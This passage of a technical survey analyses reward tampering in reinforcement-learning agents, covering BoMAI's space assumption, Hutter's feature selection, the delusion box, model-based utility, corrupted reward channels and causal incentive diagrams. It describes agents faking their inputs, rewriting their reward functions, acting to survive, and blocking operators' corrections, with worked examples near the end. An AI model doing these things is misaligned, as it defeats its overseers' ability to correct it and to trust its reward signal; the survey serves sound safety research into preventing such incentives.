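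The same construction works for random rewards if the room contains a suitable source of randomness that the actions do not affect, such as a Geiger counter. Requiring the feature to match jointly with the observations does not help, because the feature can also depend on the room's record of observations. If all such features count, hardly any accurate model is non-benign, so the Space Requirements Assumption is vacuously true and the theorem no longer shows that BoMAI is unambitious.

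Cohen and colleagues presumably have more natural features in mind, since they say that a non-benign model may not model anything recognisable. But if only recognisable features count, requiring an exact match causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model predicts the key perfectly for every action BoMAI will ever take. For one string that BoMAI will never send, however, it gives a press of 1 a probability of 0.700 when the true value is 0.701. This model is perfectly accurate on-policy, but it is non-benign because it matches no recognisable feature exactly. Under the assumption, this harmless model must use more space than $\mu$, yet rounding a probability can only make a program's task easier and may well save a cell.

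The model that gives action A a reward of 0 could save more memory, because it does not have to compute how the operator would respond to A. Since $\ell$ is the largest amount of memory the program needs at any moment, this saving lowers $\ell$ only if memory use peaks after actions that BoMAI never takes. That seems possible, because a strange message may well set off more complicated events in the room than an ordinary answer. A single accurate, non-benign model that is no heavier than $\mu$ makes the assumption false, even if that model is harmless, and the proof then no longer excludes the harmful ones.

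Allowing a small error would fix the problem with the rounded probability but not the one with action A, where the model is wrong by 0.9. A more promising repair would state the assumption in terms of what a machine calculates, since the assumption rests on the intuition that simulating outside events takes up cells. That would require looking inside the models, which Cohen and colleagues set out to avoid. Going back to the short English descriptions of 2019 would exclude most artificial features, but the result would then depend on which features English has words for.

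## Learning features that predict reward from experience

The key and the memory cell are features of the world, and people named them before asking whether a model's rewards matched them. A learner can also build features of its own out of its history and attach reward to those. "The last two observations" is such a feature, and so is "the number of steps since the last reward of 1". The learner can always compute these exactly, but they need not track anything in the world that its designers would recognise. (In a trivial sense they are real-world features too, because the learner's memory is part of the world.)

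No complete history ever occurs twice, so a learner that treated every history as a new situation could not apply anything it had learned. It needs features that summarise its history and that recur. In chess the current position is enough, and for moving objects their locations at two consecutive moments are often enough. The survey *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how experts can write such a summary by hand or a program can select one from a class of candidates. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a formula for selecting it.

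### Choosing states by code length

A map $\Phi$ takes the history and returns a state, $s_t=\Phi(h_t)$, from a finite set. This turns the learner's record into a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Hutter asks how well a Markov decision process describes that sequence. In such a process the next state depends only on the current state and action, and in his simplest version the reward depends only on the state. He measures the fit by code length, the number of bits it takes to write a sequence down exactly:

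$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi\mid h_n)=\mathrm{CL}(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+\mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})$$

The learner picks the map that needs the fewest bits to encode the states and rewards together. If a map has only one state, the state sequence takes no bits, but any pattern in the rewards is lost, so they may take many. Very detailed states make the rewards easy to predict but are themselves hard to predict. The formula leaves out observations, so the learner only has to predict the states it keeps, whereas BoMAI's world-models have to predict everything the operator types.

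For a sequence of $n$ symbols in which $m'$ different symbols occur, with frequencies $p_1,\dots,p_{m'}$, the code length is

$$\mathrm{CL}=n\,H(p)+\frac{m'-1}{2}\log_2 n,\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy $H$ is the average number of bits per symbol, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a sequence that never changes. The other term is the number of bits needed to state the frequencies. A sample of $n$ symbols determines a frequency only to within about $1/\sqrt n$, so stating each frequency takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits. To code the states, we group them by the preceding state and action, find the code length for each group and add the lengths. To code the rewards, we group them by the state in which they occurred.

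The formula omits a constant number of bits per group, which is harmless as long as states repeat. Taken literally, it assigns a code length of zero to the map that keeps the entire history, because every group then contains a single symbol. Hutter notes that this coding method fails for that map.

### Two examples with 64 steps

Suppose each observation is one bit, the agent has only one action, and the reward equals the current bit. The record has 64 steps, with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. One candidate map has a single state, which is equivalent to having no state, and the other uses the current bit as the state.

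With no state, the code can only count how often each reward occurs. Even if the 64 rewards alternate perfectly, it encodes them like tosses of a fair coin, which takes $64+\tfrac12\log_2 64=67$ bits.

When the state is the bit, it determines the reward, so the rewards have a code length of zero. If the bits alternate, each state always leads to the other, so the states also have a code length of zero. If the bits are random, each state occurs 32 times and leads to each possible successor half the time. For each state, encoding its successors takes $32+\tfrac12\log_2 32=34.5$ bits, for a total of 69 bits across the two states.

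| Bits | Map | States | Rewards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | No state | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| Alternating | Current bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | No state | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| Random | Current bit | 69 | 0 | 69 |

So the criterion accepts the bit when the bits alternate, which saves 67 bits, and rejects it when they are random, even though the bit determines the reward exactly in both cases.

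Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, counts every possible symbol in the formula, not only those that occur, as his 2008 worked example already did. The conclusions stay the same with this count, which gives the bit a code length of 10 against 67 when the bits alternate and 74 against 67 when they are random.

Over $n$ steps, with the 2008 count, using the random bit as the state takes $\tfrac12\log_2 n-1$ more bits than having no state. This difference grows with more data, from 2 bits at 64 steps to about 9 at a million. Each map requires recording the random bits once, either as rewards or as states, but the map with more states also requires recording more frequencies.

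Hutter's own example gives a different result. The observations are fair coin tosses, and the reward is twice the previous bit plus the current one, so it can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. At 64 steps, his formulas give 137 bits with no state, 148 with the latest bit as the state and 112 with the latest two bits. Keeping two bits gives the lowest total because each bit enters the state once but helps predict two rewards.

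### When the rejected feature is the useful one

In the example above, rejecting the random bit does not harm the agent because its only action cannot change the reward. Suppose instead that the agent sees a random bit, then names a bit, and gets a reward of 1 if the two match. An agent that keeps the bit as its state can get 1 every time, while an agent with no state can expect only 0.5, whatever it does.

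We can apply the criterion to 64 steps in which the agent named bits at random, letting the reward depend on the previous state, the action and the next state, as Hutter's more general formula of 2009 allows. With no state, there are two groups of 32 rewards, one for each action, and half the rewards in each group are 1. Coding them takes 69 bits. With the bit as the state, there are four groups of 16 state transitions. Each group takes $16+\tfrac12\log_2 16=18$ bits, or 72 in total, and the rewards add no bits if we count only the symbols that occur. The criterion therefore rejects a feature that would double the agent's reward, and the gap again grows with the length of the record.

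The choice of map also depends on how the agent behaved. If the record contained only matches, every reward would be 1, and the map with no state would have a penalty of 0. The penalty for the bit would still be 69, even though the agent had needed it to earn those rewards.

Later versions of the cost give more weight to the rewards. Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, used

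$$\mathrm{Cost}_\alpha=\alpha\,\mathrm{CL}(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n}),$$

with a small $\alpha$. In the original random-bit example, the bit now costs $69\alpha$ and no state costs $67(1-\alpha)$, so the bit wins once $\alpha$ is below about 0.49. They also multiplied the bits spent on frequencies by a factor $\beta$, because with limited data that part of the cost can swamp the rest. They assert that neither weight matters once there is a great deal of data. The random bit is an exception, since the two maps tie on everything that grows in proportion to $n$, and even a slight tilt towards rewards eventually decides the matter.

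Their algorithm searched at random through maps based on recent actions and observations, kept the best one, and learned which actions were worth taking in the states that map produced. On four test problems it did better than two earlier methods and about as well as MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that averages over all maps of this kind up to a chosen depth. This is some evidence that committing to one good map need not reduce performance much.

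Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, dropped the state term, arguing that it contains no information about long-term reward. They minimise the code length of the rewards plus $\mathrm{CL}(\Phi)$, the number of bits needed to describe the map. This version accepts the bit in both random examples, as long as describing the map takes fewer bits than encoding the rewards would.

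The drawback is that only $\mathrm{CL}(\Phi)$ now penalises a map with so many states that each contains a single reward. Yang-Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by building states from a filtered set of yes-or-no questions about the history. They keep the questions that make some reward much more likely than the alternatives, and use a lower threshold for rare rewards, which ordinary selection methods tend to ignore. They then average over many models built on the remaining questions. They tested the agent on controlling simulated epidemics.

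Hutter had tried a different remedy in 2009, which he called ICost. He summed over all possible state sequences so that only the rewards needed coding, which lowers the penalty for having many states. *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* (2010) proves that the map with the lowest ICost eventually leads to the parameters of the best model of its kind if there are finitely many candidate maps, a finite-state machine with bounded memory generates the environment, and the frequencies of the agent's actions converge.

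But ICost also excludes the bit in the naming game. ICost sums over the states, which treats the bit as unseen, and a learner that can't see the bit can predict each reward no better than a coin toss. Coding the rewards therefore takes about 64 bits with or without the state, and the larger model needs extra bits for its parameters. The agent does see the bit before it acts, which makes the bit valuable, but ICost doesn't account for this.

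### Maps that agree on the record

The map affects the cost only through the labels it gives to the steps in the record. Two maps that label every recorded step identically therefore have the same cost, even if they would label some future step differently. Hutter added $\mathrm{CL}(\Phi)$ in 2009 partly to break such ties in favour of the simpler map.

Suppose each observation contains a video frame of the key and a copy of the number in the memory cell. One map uses the key in the frame as its state, and another uses the number. As long as the agent has sent only ordinary answers and no fault has occurred, the two maps produce the same states and have the same cost, much as the key and cell models had a likelihood ratio of 1. The choice then depends on which map has the shorter description. A program that reads the number is probably shorter than one that recognises a finger on a key in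 a video, which would favour the cell.

In the 2009 version, the history available to the map includes the reward that has just arrived, so a map can copy that reward and use it as the state. In both 64-step examples, this map scores exactly the same as one that uses the observed bit. The learner would then have a state that predicts reward perfectly but refers to nothing beyond the reward signal. A map cannot do this in the 2008 version, because the state comes before the reward.

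### Several features and a reward for each

A single list of states becomes unmanageable when the world has many parts, since twenty yes-or-no features already give about a million combinations. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, therefore extended the criterion to states made of $m$ binary features, $x=(x^1,\dots,x^m)$. A dynamic Bayesian network is a diagram, $G$, that shows which of the current features influence each feature at the next step. If $u^i$ stands for the features that influence feature $i$, the probability of moving from $x$ to $x'$ under action $a$ is

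$$P(x'\mid x,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P^a(x'^i\mid u^i).$$

The learner now chooses the features and the diagram together, to minimise

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi,G\mid h_n)=\mathrm{CL}(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+\mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},a_{1:n}).$$

Hutter illustrates this with a robot that cleans two rooms, A and B. It sees only whether its current room is clean. A room gets dirty again three days after cleaning. The robot receives a reward of 1 per day for each clean room and loses 1 whenever it moves or cleans. His features are the robot's location and, for each room, the number of days since the robot last cleaned it, capped at 3.

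The robot calculates these day counts from its own past actions, so it can predict the reward from room A while it is in room B. In Hutter's example, the count always agrees with the state of the room. If a child walked into room A with muddy boots while the robot was in B, the room would get dirty but the count wouldn't change. The robot attaches reward to its count, which reliably indicates a clean floor only while nothing but time and the robot affects the floor.

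Each feature needs its own share of the reward. Averaging the rewards that arrived while a feature was on doesn't work. If every reward were 1, each feature would get an average of 1, and ten features would together predict a reward of 10. In *Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Hutter instead fits weights to the total,

$$R(x)=w_0+w_1x^1+\dots+w_mx^m,$$

choosing those that minimise the sum of squared errors. Up to a term that depends only on $n$, the rewards then cost $\tfrac n2\log_2(\text{squared error})+\tfrac{m+2}{2}\log_2 n$ bits. Hutter rules out having a teacher specify each feature's reward in advance, because the learner invents the features as it goes and nobody outside knows what they are.

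If two features have always agreed, the data do not determine their weights. Suppose $x^1$ is the key in the video frame and $x^2$ is the number in the cell, and both have always equalled the reward. Any weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ and $w_0=0$ fit the data perfectly. In such cases Hutter uses the pseudo-inverse, a standard method that picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here it sets both weights to one half.

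If the agent now considers the peculiar string, after which the key shows 0 and the cell holds 1, the formula predicts a reward of 0.5. An agent whose ordinary answers earn 0.7 would not send the string, but one whose ordinary answers earn 0.4 would. The half comes from a convention for solving equations, and nothing in the agent's experience supports it. (The cost criterion would normally drop one of two identical features to save bits, but it gives no reason to drop one rather than the other.)

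### Reward predictors on latent states

Current systems usually replace the discrete states with a latent state, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the observations. The DeepMDP framework, which *Decoupled Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction for Discrete Grids* (2025) builds on, trains three networks together. The first turns the input into a latent state $z$, the second predicts the reward from $z$ and the action, and the third predicts the next $z$. When a single observation isn't enough, the 2025 paper feeds the history of observations and actions through a network with memory.

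The training loss has two parts that resemble Hutter's two code lengths. One penalises errors in the predicted reward, and the other penalises errors in the predicted next latent state. With only the second part, the network could eliminate its error by giving every history the same $z$, just as a sequence with only one state takes no bits to encode in Hutter's formula. The reward part prevents this if the rewards in the data vary.

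The Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues are the best-known systems of this general kind. They train their latent state to reconstruct observations as well as predict reward, so it has to retain much that is irrelevant to reward. They then improve their policy on sequences that the learned model generates, using its predicted rewards instead of real ones.

In both designs, the reward predictor trains on the rewards in the agent's record, which are the numbers the agent's program received. Accidents such as a flipped bit therefore push the predictor towards the arriving signal, just as they push a Bayesian learner. If the key and the cell have always agreed, a predictor that follows the key has the same loss as one that follows the cell.

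A neural network has no explicit prior to settle such a tie, so the outcome depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Reconstructing observations can force $z$ to contain both the key and the cell, but the reward predictor can still use either one.

Designers also do not always want a latent state that retains everything. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that restricting an agent to very few abstract states may help it handle larger and more complex tasks, but make its predictions less precise. An agent with so few states might assign the same state to a pressed key and an overwritten cell. It could then predict only one reward for both, even if the reward predictor were later changed.

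### Recovering a transition model from a policy

An agent that learned without an explicit model of its environment may still contain a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that querying a sufficiently capable agent is enough to work out approximately how its environment behaves.

Their environment has finitely many states, which the agent fully observes, and probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions. The agent is a policy that takes the history and a goal and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as capable if, for every goal of this size, its probability of success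 is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. Its policy then determines estimates $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses goals that give the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals. For example, the goal could be to send 100 answers and receive either at most $k$ presses of the 1 key or more than $k$. Each option requires a different first action, and a capable agent takes the one for the likelier option. If the operator presses 1 seven times out of ten, the agent's choice switches near $k=70$ as $k$ increases. One can therefore infer the probability of a 1 from where the switch happens, without looking inside the agent or asking it for a forecast.

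For a transition with probability 0.7 and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.07 when $n=101$ and 0.007 when $n=10{,}001$. Rare events are harder to recover, since for a transition with probability 0.001, the bound at $n=101$ is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable in this sense without having learned how often rare events happen, such as a stray particle flipping a bit.

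Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing at all follows about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in the very next step. (They call such agents myopic, in a stricter sense than BoMAI is.)

They tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is now the goal length that the agent could handle well on average. The environment was small, but the result suggests that the method can work even when the agent fails at some goals.

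None of this shows which feature an agent's reward stands for. The environment in the theorem has no reward function, and whoever queries the agent supplies the goal. A capable agent would get the key pressed or get a 1 into the cell, whichever it was asked to do. The recovered model would include the peculiar string's effects on the key and the cell, but those effects are the same whether the agent wants key presses or a 1 in the cell.

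The recovered model also leaves out some causal information. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities generally don't reveal which of two variables at the same time step causes the other. If the key and the cell change within one step, the model gives the probability of each combination but may not show that pressing the key sets the cell.

Inverse reinforcement learning does try to infer a reward function, by taking a policy and a model of the environment and looking for rewards that would make the policy a good one. Recovering the model first and then using it to infer the reward would require an agent that accepts many different goals, but the agent in the question about the key and the cell has one reward of its own. According to Richens and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning can also fully determine a reward function only from optimal policies in several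 environments. For example, an agent that has only worked where tampering is impossible behaves the same whether it is pursuing key presses or the contents of the cell.

The recovered model could still help people overseeing such an agent. If they learned from it that the string overwrites the cell, they would know that the agent's policy already encodes what the agent would need in order to tamper. Richens and colleagues caution that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

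The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state. In the original problem, the agent receives a number and may never see the key. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about variables it cannot observe to be equally capable.

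## Reward as a function of the hidden state of the world

A designer who wants the agent to care about a key it cannot see can include the key in the agent's model as part of a hidden state, along with the mechanism that converts key presses into the numbers the agent receives. The goal can then be a function of the hidden state rather than of the numbers. Several such proposals respond to a 2011 argument about agents whose goals depend only on their inputs.

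### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, start from AIXI and add a "delusion box". The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, but the agent receives $o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$, where $d_t:\mathcal O\to\mathcal O$ is a program that the agent sends along with its ordinary action. In their notation, an observation includes the reward. The box represents any way an agent can alter its own inputs, such as putting a piece of paper in front of a camera.

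They compare four agents that plan in the same way but value different things.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that signal success at a goal, the sooner the better | Feeds itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Guessing its next observation correctly | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to guess |
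| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many candidate worlds as possible | Does not use it consistently |

Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent believes with probability $P$ that the box exists, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per step if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. It then expects at least $P$ per step from using the box, and at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$ from leaving it alone. The upper bound assumes that the agent would always get the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. So the agent starts using the box by the time $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is about 0.71 for $\bar r=0.6$. An agent that expects less reward in a world without a box would start at a lower $P$.

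The goal-seeking agent halves the value of its goal for every step it waits. If it could fake the right observations in 3 steps but would need 10 to actually reach the goal, the box is worth using once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or just under 1 per cent. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it makes fewer mistakes learning that some box exists than learning exactly how the world behind the box behaves. The knowledge-seeking agent has reason to avoid the box, because it cannot learn anything about that world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not fully prove them.

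The reinforcement-learning agent can replace only its reward and still observe everything else accurately, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up their accurate view of the world. This matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can overwrite the agent's program. An agent with a box gets a perfect reward as long as its program stays intact. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that, in a simple case with only one alternative program, the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent, which guards its camera against all interference, has much the same motive.

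### Utility on the states of a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, observes that he cares whether his dogs are happy even when they are out of sight in the kitchen. He judges their happiness from his mental model of the house, and he has no wish to fool himself about it. He proposes building agents the same way, in two steps. The agent first finds the single most probable model of its history $h$,

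$$\hat q=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where the prior $\rho(q)$ shrinks with the length of the program $q$. It then computes utility on the model's internal states:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,\hat q)\;u_{\hat q}(h,z).$$

Here $z$ is a possible sequence of internal states, and $u_{\hat q}$ gives the value of that sequence. If the model contains a variable for the key, the designers can set $u_{\hat q}$ to 1 when that variable is 1. An agent that considers the peculiar string then predicts a 1 in the cell and a 0 on the key, so it values the outcome at 0.

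The result is still a function of the history, because the history is all the information the agent has. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places Hibbard's proposal and several others within a general class of utility functions on histories, and shows how to define optimal policies for that class.

Hibbard gives two small examples in which such an agent chooses not to use a delusion box. In the simpler one, a variable that the agent can observe directly is set to a random value, 0 or 1, every four steps. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the variable's next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. The agent could use the box to observe whatever it likes, but its utility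 depends on the variable itself, so it needs accurate observations.

This incentive disappears when the agent has nothing left to learn from observation. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it neither gains nor loses by using the box.

### Two models with opposite utilities

Hibbard's other example shows how much the method requires of the model. The world has three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each 0 or 1. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. With probability 0.99, $s$ becomes 1 if the previous $r$ and $v$ differed and 0 if they matched; with probability 0.01, these values are reversed. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$, and it earns 1 for naming $r$. The designers don't know the variables in advance, so they specify the target as "the environment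 variable that is not observed", and the agent looks for a variable in its learned model that fits this description.

A second model could store $\tilde r=1-r$ in place of $r$, with the other rules adjusted to compensate. It assigns the same probability as the first model to every sequence of observations, so no evidence can favour the first model over it. It also has exactly one unobserved variable, so it matches the specification. But an agent with this model reports the opposite of $r$, so it is wrong whenever it would have been right with the first model.

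The second model needs extra negations, so its program is slightly longer and Hibbard's prior favours the original. That works here because the world does follow the shorter rules. In general, though, the choice between two such models depends on a few bits of program length, as did the choice between the key model and the cell model. Those earlier models predicted different rewards, so a test could decide between them, but these two agree under every possible test and differ only in what their internal states stand for.

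For an agent in the physical world, the specification might be a person's name, description and photographs. Hibbard accepts that it may match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. On a web page titled *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he adds that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler things to worry about than deluding itself. If he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while drying his hair. ("Wireheading" is the common name for seizing one's own reward signal, after rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their brains.)

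### Corrupt-reward decision processes

Hibbard's designers say which variable matters. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can do if it has to learn this from the rewards themselves, knowing that some of them may be false. They extended the Markov decision process with a second reward. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which measures what the designers want, and a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

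$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In most states, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In the state that follows the peculiar string, it turns a true reward of 0 into an observed reward of 1. The same formula covers a house robot that gets full reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. This error is much harder to handle than random noise, which averages out, because the shower causes the same false reading every time.

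"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent by its regret, the difference between the total true reward it gets and the most that any policy could have got in the same world. It proves an impossibility result: if the designers do not rule out any true reward function or corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

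The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose that in the original world, an ordinary answer for which the operator presses the 1 key is worth 1 and the peculiar string is worth 0. In the mirror world, the string is worth 1 and the ordinary answer is worth 0, even though the operator still approves of it. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way.

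Suppose that over $t$ steps its policy collects a true total of $G$ in the original world. It then collects $t-G$ in the mirror world. If the best and worst possible totals in the original are $M$ and $m$, the best possible total in the mirror world is $t-m$. Adding the two regrets gives

$$(M-G)+\big((t-m)-(t-G)\big)=M-m,$$

so in at least one of the two worlds the regret is $(M-m)/2$ or more. If the totals could range from 0 to 100, every policy falls at least 50 short in one of them.

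Experiments do not help with this. Covering the camera would show an agent which feature determines the number it receives, but that number is the same in both worlds. The worlds differ in how valuable that number is, and this difference does not affect anything the agent observes.

Few designers would take the mirror world seriously, so Everitt and colleagues also considered assumptions much more favourable to the agent: at most a known number $q$ of states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Even then, a Bayesian agent can do almost as badly as possible, whether it maximises observed reward or treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward.

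For example, suppose six states show rewards of $\tfrac16,\tfrac26,\dots,1$, and at most two of them are corrupt. An agent that trusts the rewards it sees will settle in the state that shows 1. But the true rewards of the states showing 1 and $\tfrac16$ might be swapped, since that would corrupt only two states. The agent would then lose $\tfrac56$ on every step. With $n$ such states, the loss approaches $1-1/n$ per step.

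This is a worst case, and a Bayesian agent that is right to think such a swap unlikely will usually do well. But the result shows that an agent is not safe merely because it treats reward as evidence about something else, since it still needs evidence that bears on the question.

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so no other observation can reveal that the reward is overstated. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent receive information about one state while it is in another. Stories, an expert's demonstrations and careful human evaluations can all provide this information. Suppose there are two states, and in each the agent is told that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. If at most one state distorts what the agent is told, both values must be correct, because a false value would require both states to distort it in the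 same way. Under the same assumption, an ordinary learner that observes a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 can conclude only that at least one of them is correct.

In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it receives reports of each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states, in which case it takes a majority vote. This works for faults that depend on where the agent is, such as water in a sensor. If an operator misjudges a certain kind of answer, the same error will appear in the reports from every state, so the majority vote will be wrong too.

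### Reading incentives from a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) shifted the focus from what an agent can learn to what it has a reason to do. It used causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

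An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and would get more reward as a result. Such a thing must lie on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. So if no path from an action to a reward passes through the memory cell, the agent has no reason to alter the cell for the sake of reward. If there is such a path, the agent may or may not have a reason, because an arrow in the diagram shows only that one thing can affect another.

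*MONA* (2025) applies this criterion to training in which each action earns only an immediate reward and an overseer's approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows lead from an action $a_i$ to every later state and reward, so the learner may have an incentive to control all of them. Under *MONA*'s scheme, the incentive extends only to the immediate state, reward and approval. This removes the incentive to tamper now for the sake of later reward, though the criterion still permits an incentive to influence the approval.

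As with BoMAI, a diagram of the real set-up is no guide to an agent that plans with a model whose arrows run differently.

### Tampering with the reward function

In the example of the box and the camera, an agent could interfere in two ways, each needing a different remedy. It could rewrite the program that reads the digits, which Everitt and colleagues call reward-function tampering, or put a piece of paper in front of the camera, which they call tampering with the function's input.

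Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the reward function that the computer is running at time $t$, so that the state $S_t$ earns $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. At time $k$, a standard agent chooses actions to maximise

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\Big].$$

The functions $\Theta_{k+1},\Theta_{k+2},\dots$ lie in the future, so the agent's actions can change them. An idea that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs is to score all future states with the function in force now:

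$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)\Big].$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. Since $\Theta_k$ was fixed before the agent chose its action, no action can alter it.

Suppose ten steps remain and honest work earns a reward of 1 per step. The agent could instead use one step, for no reward, to replace its reward function with one that gives 5 per step in states where the original gives 0. The standard agent expects $0+9\times5=45$ from rewriting and 10 from working, so it rewrites. The current-function agent scores the nine states after the rewrite with the original function, so it expects 0 from rewriting and 10 from working, and it works.

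This does not settle how the agent treats people who want to correct its reward function. Suppose the operators will install a new function after three more steps, and it rewards a different task that the current function values at 0. The agent could use one step now to block the update.

If the agent takes into account that it will follow the new function once the operators install it, it expects 3 from cooperating, because only the first three steps will go to the current task. Blocking the update takes one step and leaves nine for the current task, so the agent expects 9 and blocks. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it will keep choosing actions by the current function even after an update. It therefore mistakenly expects 10 from cooperating, compared with 9 from blocking, and this mistake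 allows the operators to correct it because it leads the agent to let the update through.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The function is corrected if the agent passes the user's tile, and other tiles let the agent edit it directly.

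- The standard agent edits the function so that rocks and diamonds both pay, and collects both.
- The TI-considering agent avoids the user and the editing tiles, and collects rocks.
- The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user, receives the correction, and collects diamonds.

These conclusions depend on assumptions that appear as missing arrows in a diagram. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The value of a state must not depend on which reward function is running at the time. For the TI-considering agent, the function must also carry no information about how the world will behave, or the agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction.

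### Tampering with the inputs

An agent that scores the future with its current reward function can still gain by tampering with its camera. Suppose the function's only input is an image $O_t$, and the agent can use one step to tape a picture to the lens. From then on, the unaltered function returns 5 per step, although the actual state is worth nothing. The current-function agent expects 45 from this, the same as the standard agent.

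The remedy that Everitt and colleagues take from Hibbard is to apply the reward function to the agent's belief about the state, $B_t$, instead of to the image. Combined with the current function, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(B_t;\Theta_k)\Big].$$

An agent that has taped a picture to its own lens knows that the picture is there. Its belief about the state doesn't improve, so the plan earns nothing. For ten steps, the possible combinations give these totals:

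| What the agent adds up | Work | Rewrite the function | Fake the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, scored by the function then in force | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| Images, scored by the current function | 10 | 0 | 45 |
| Beliefs, scored by the function then in force | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| Beliefs, scored by the current function | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Only the objective in the last row makes honest work the best plan in both cases.

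An agent that gets both its observations and its reward from the same camera has one reason not to tamper with it, since it may need the information. If the reward function uses a separate camera, the agent no longer has that reason to leave the reward camera alone.

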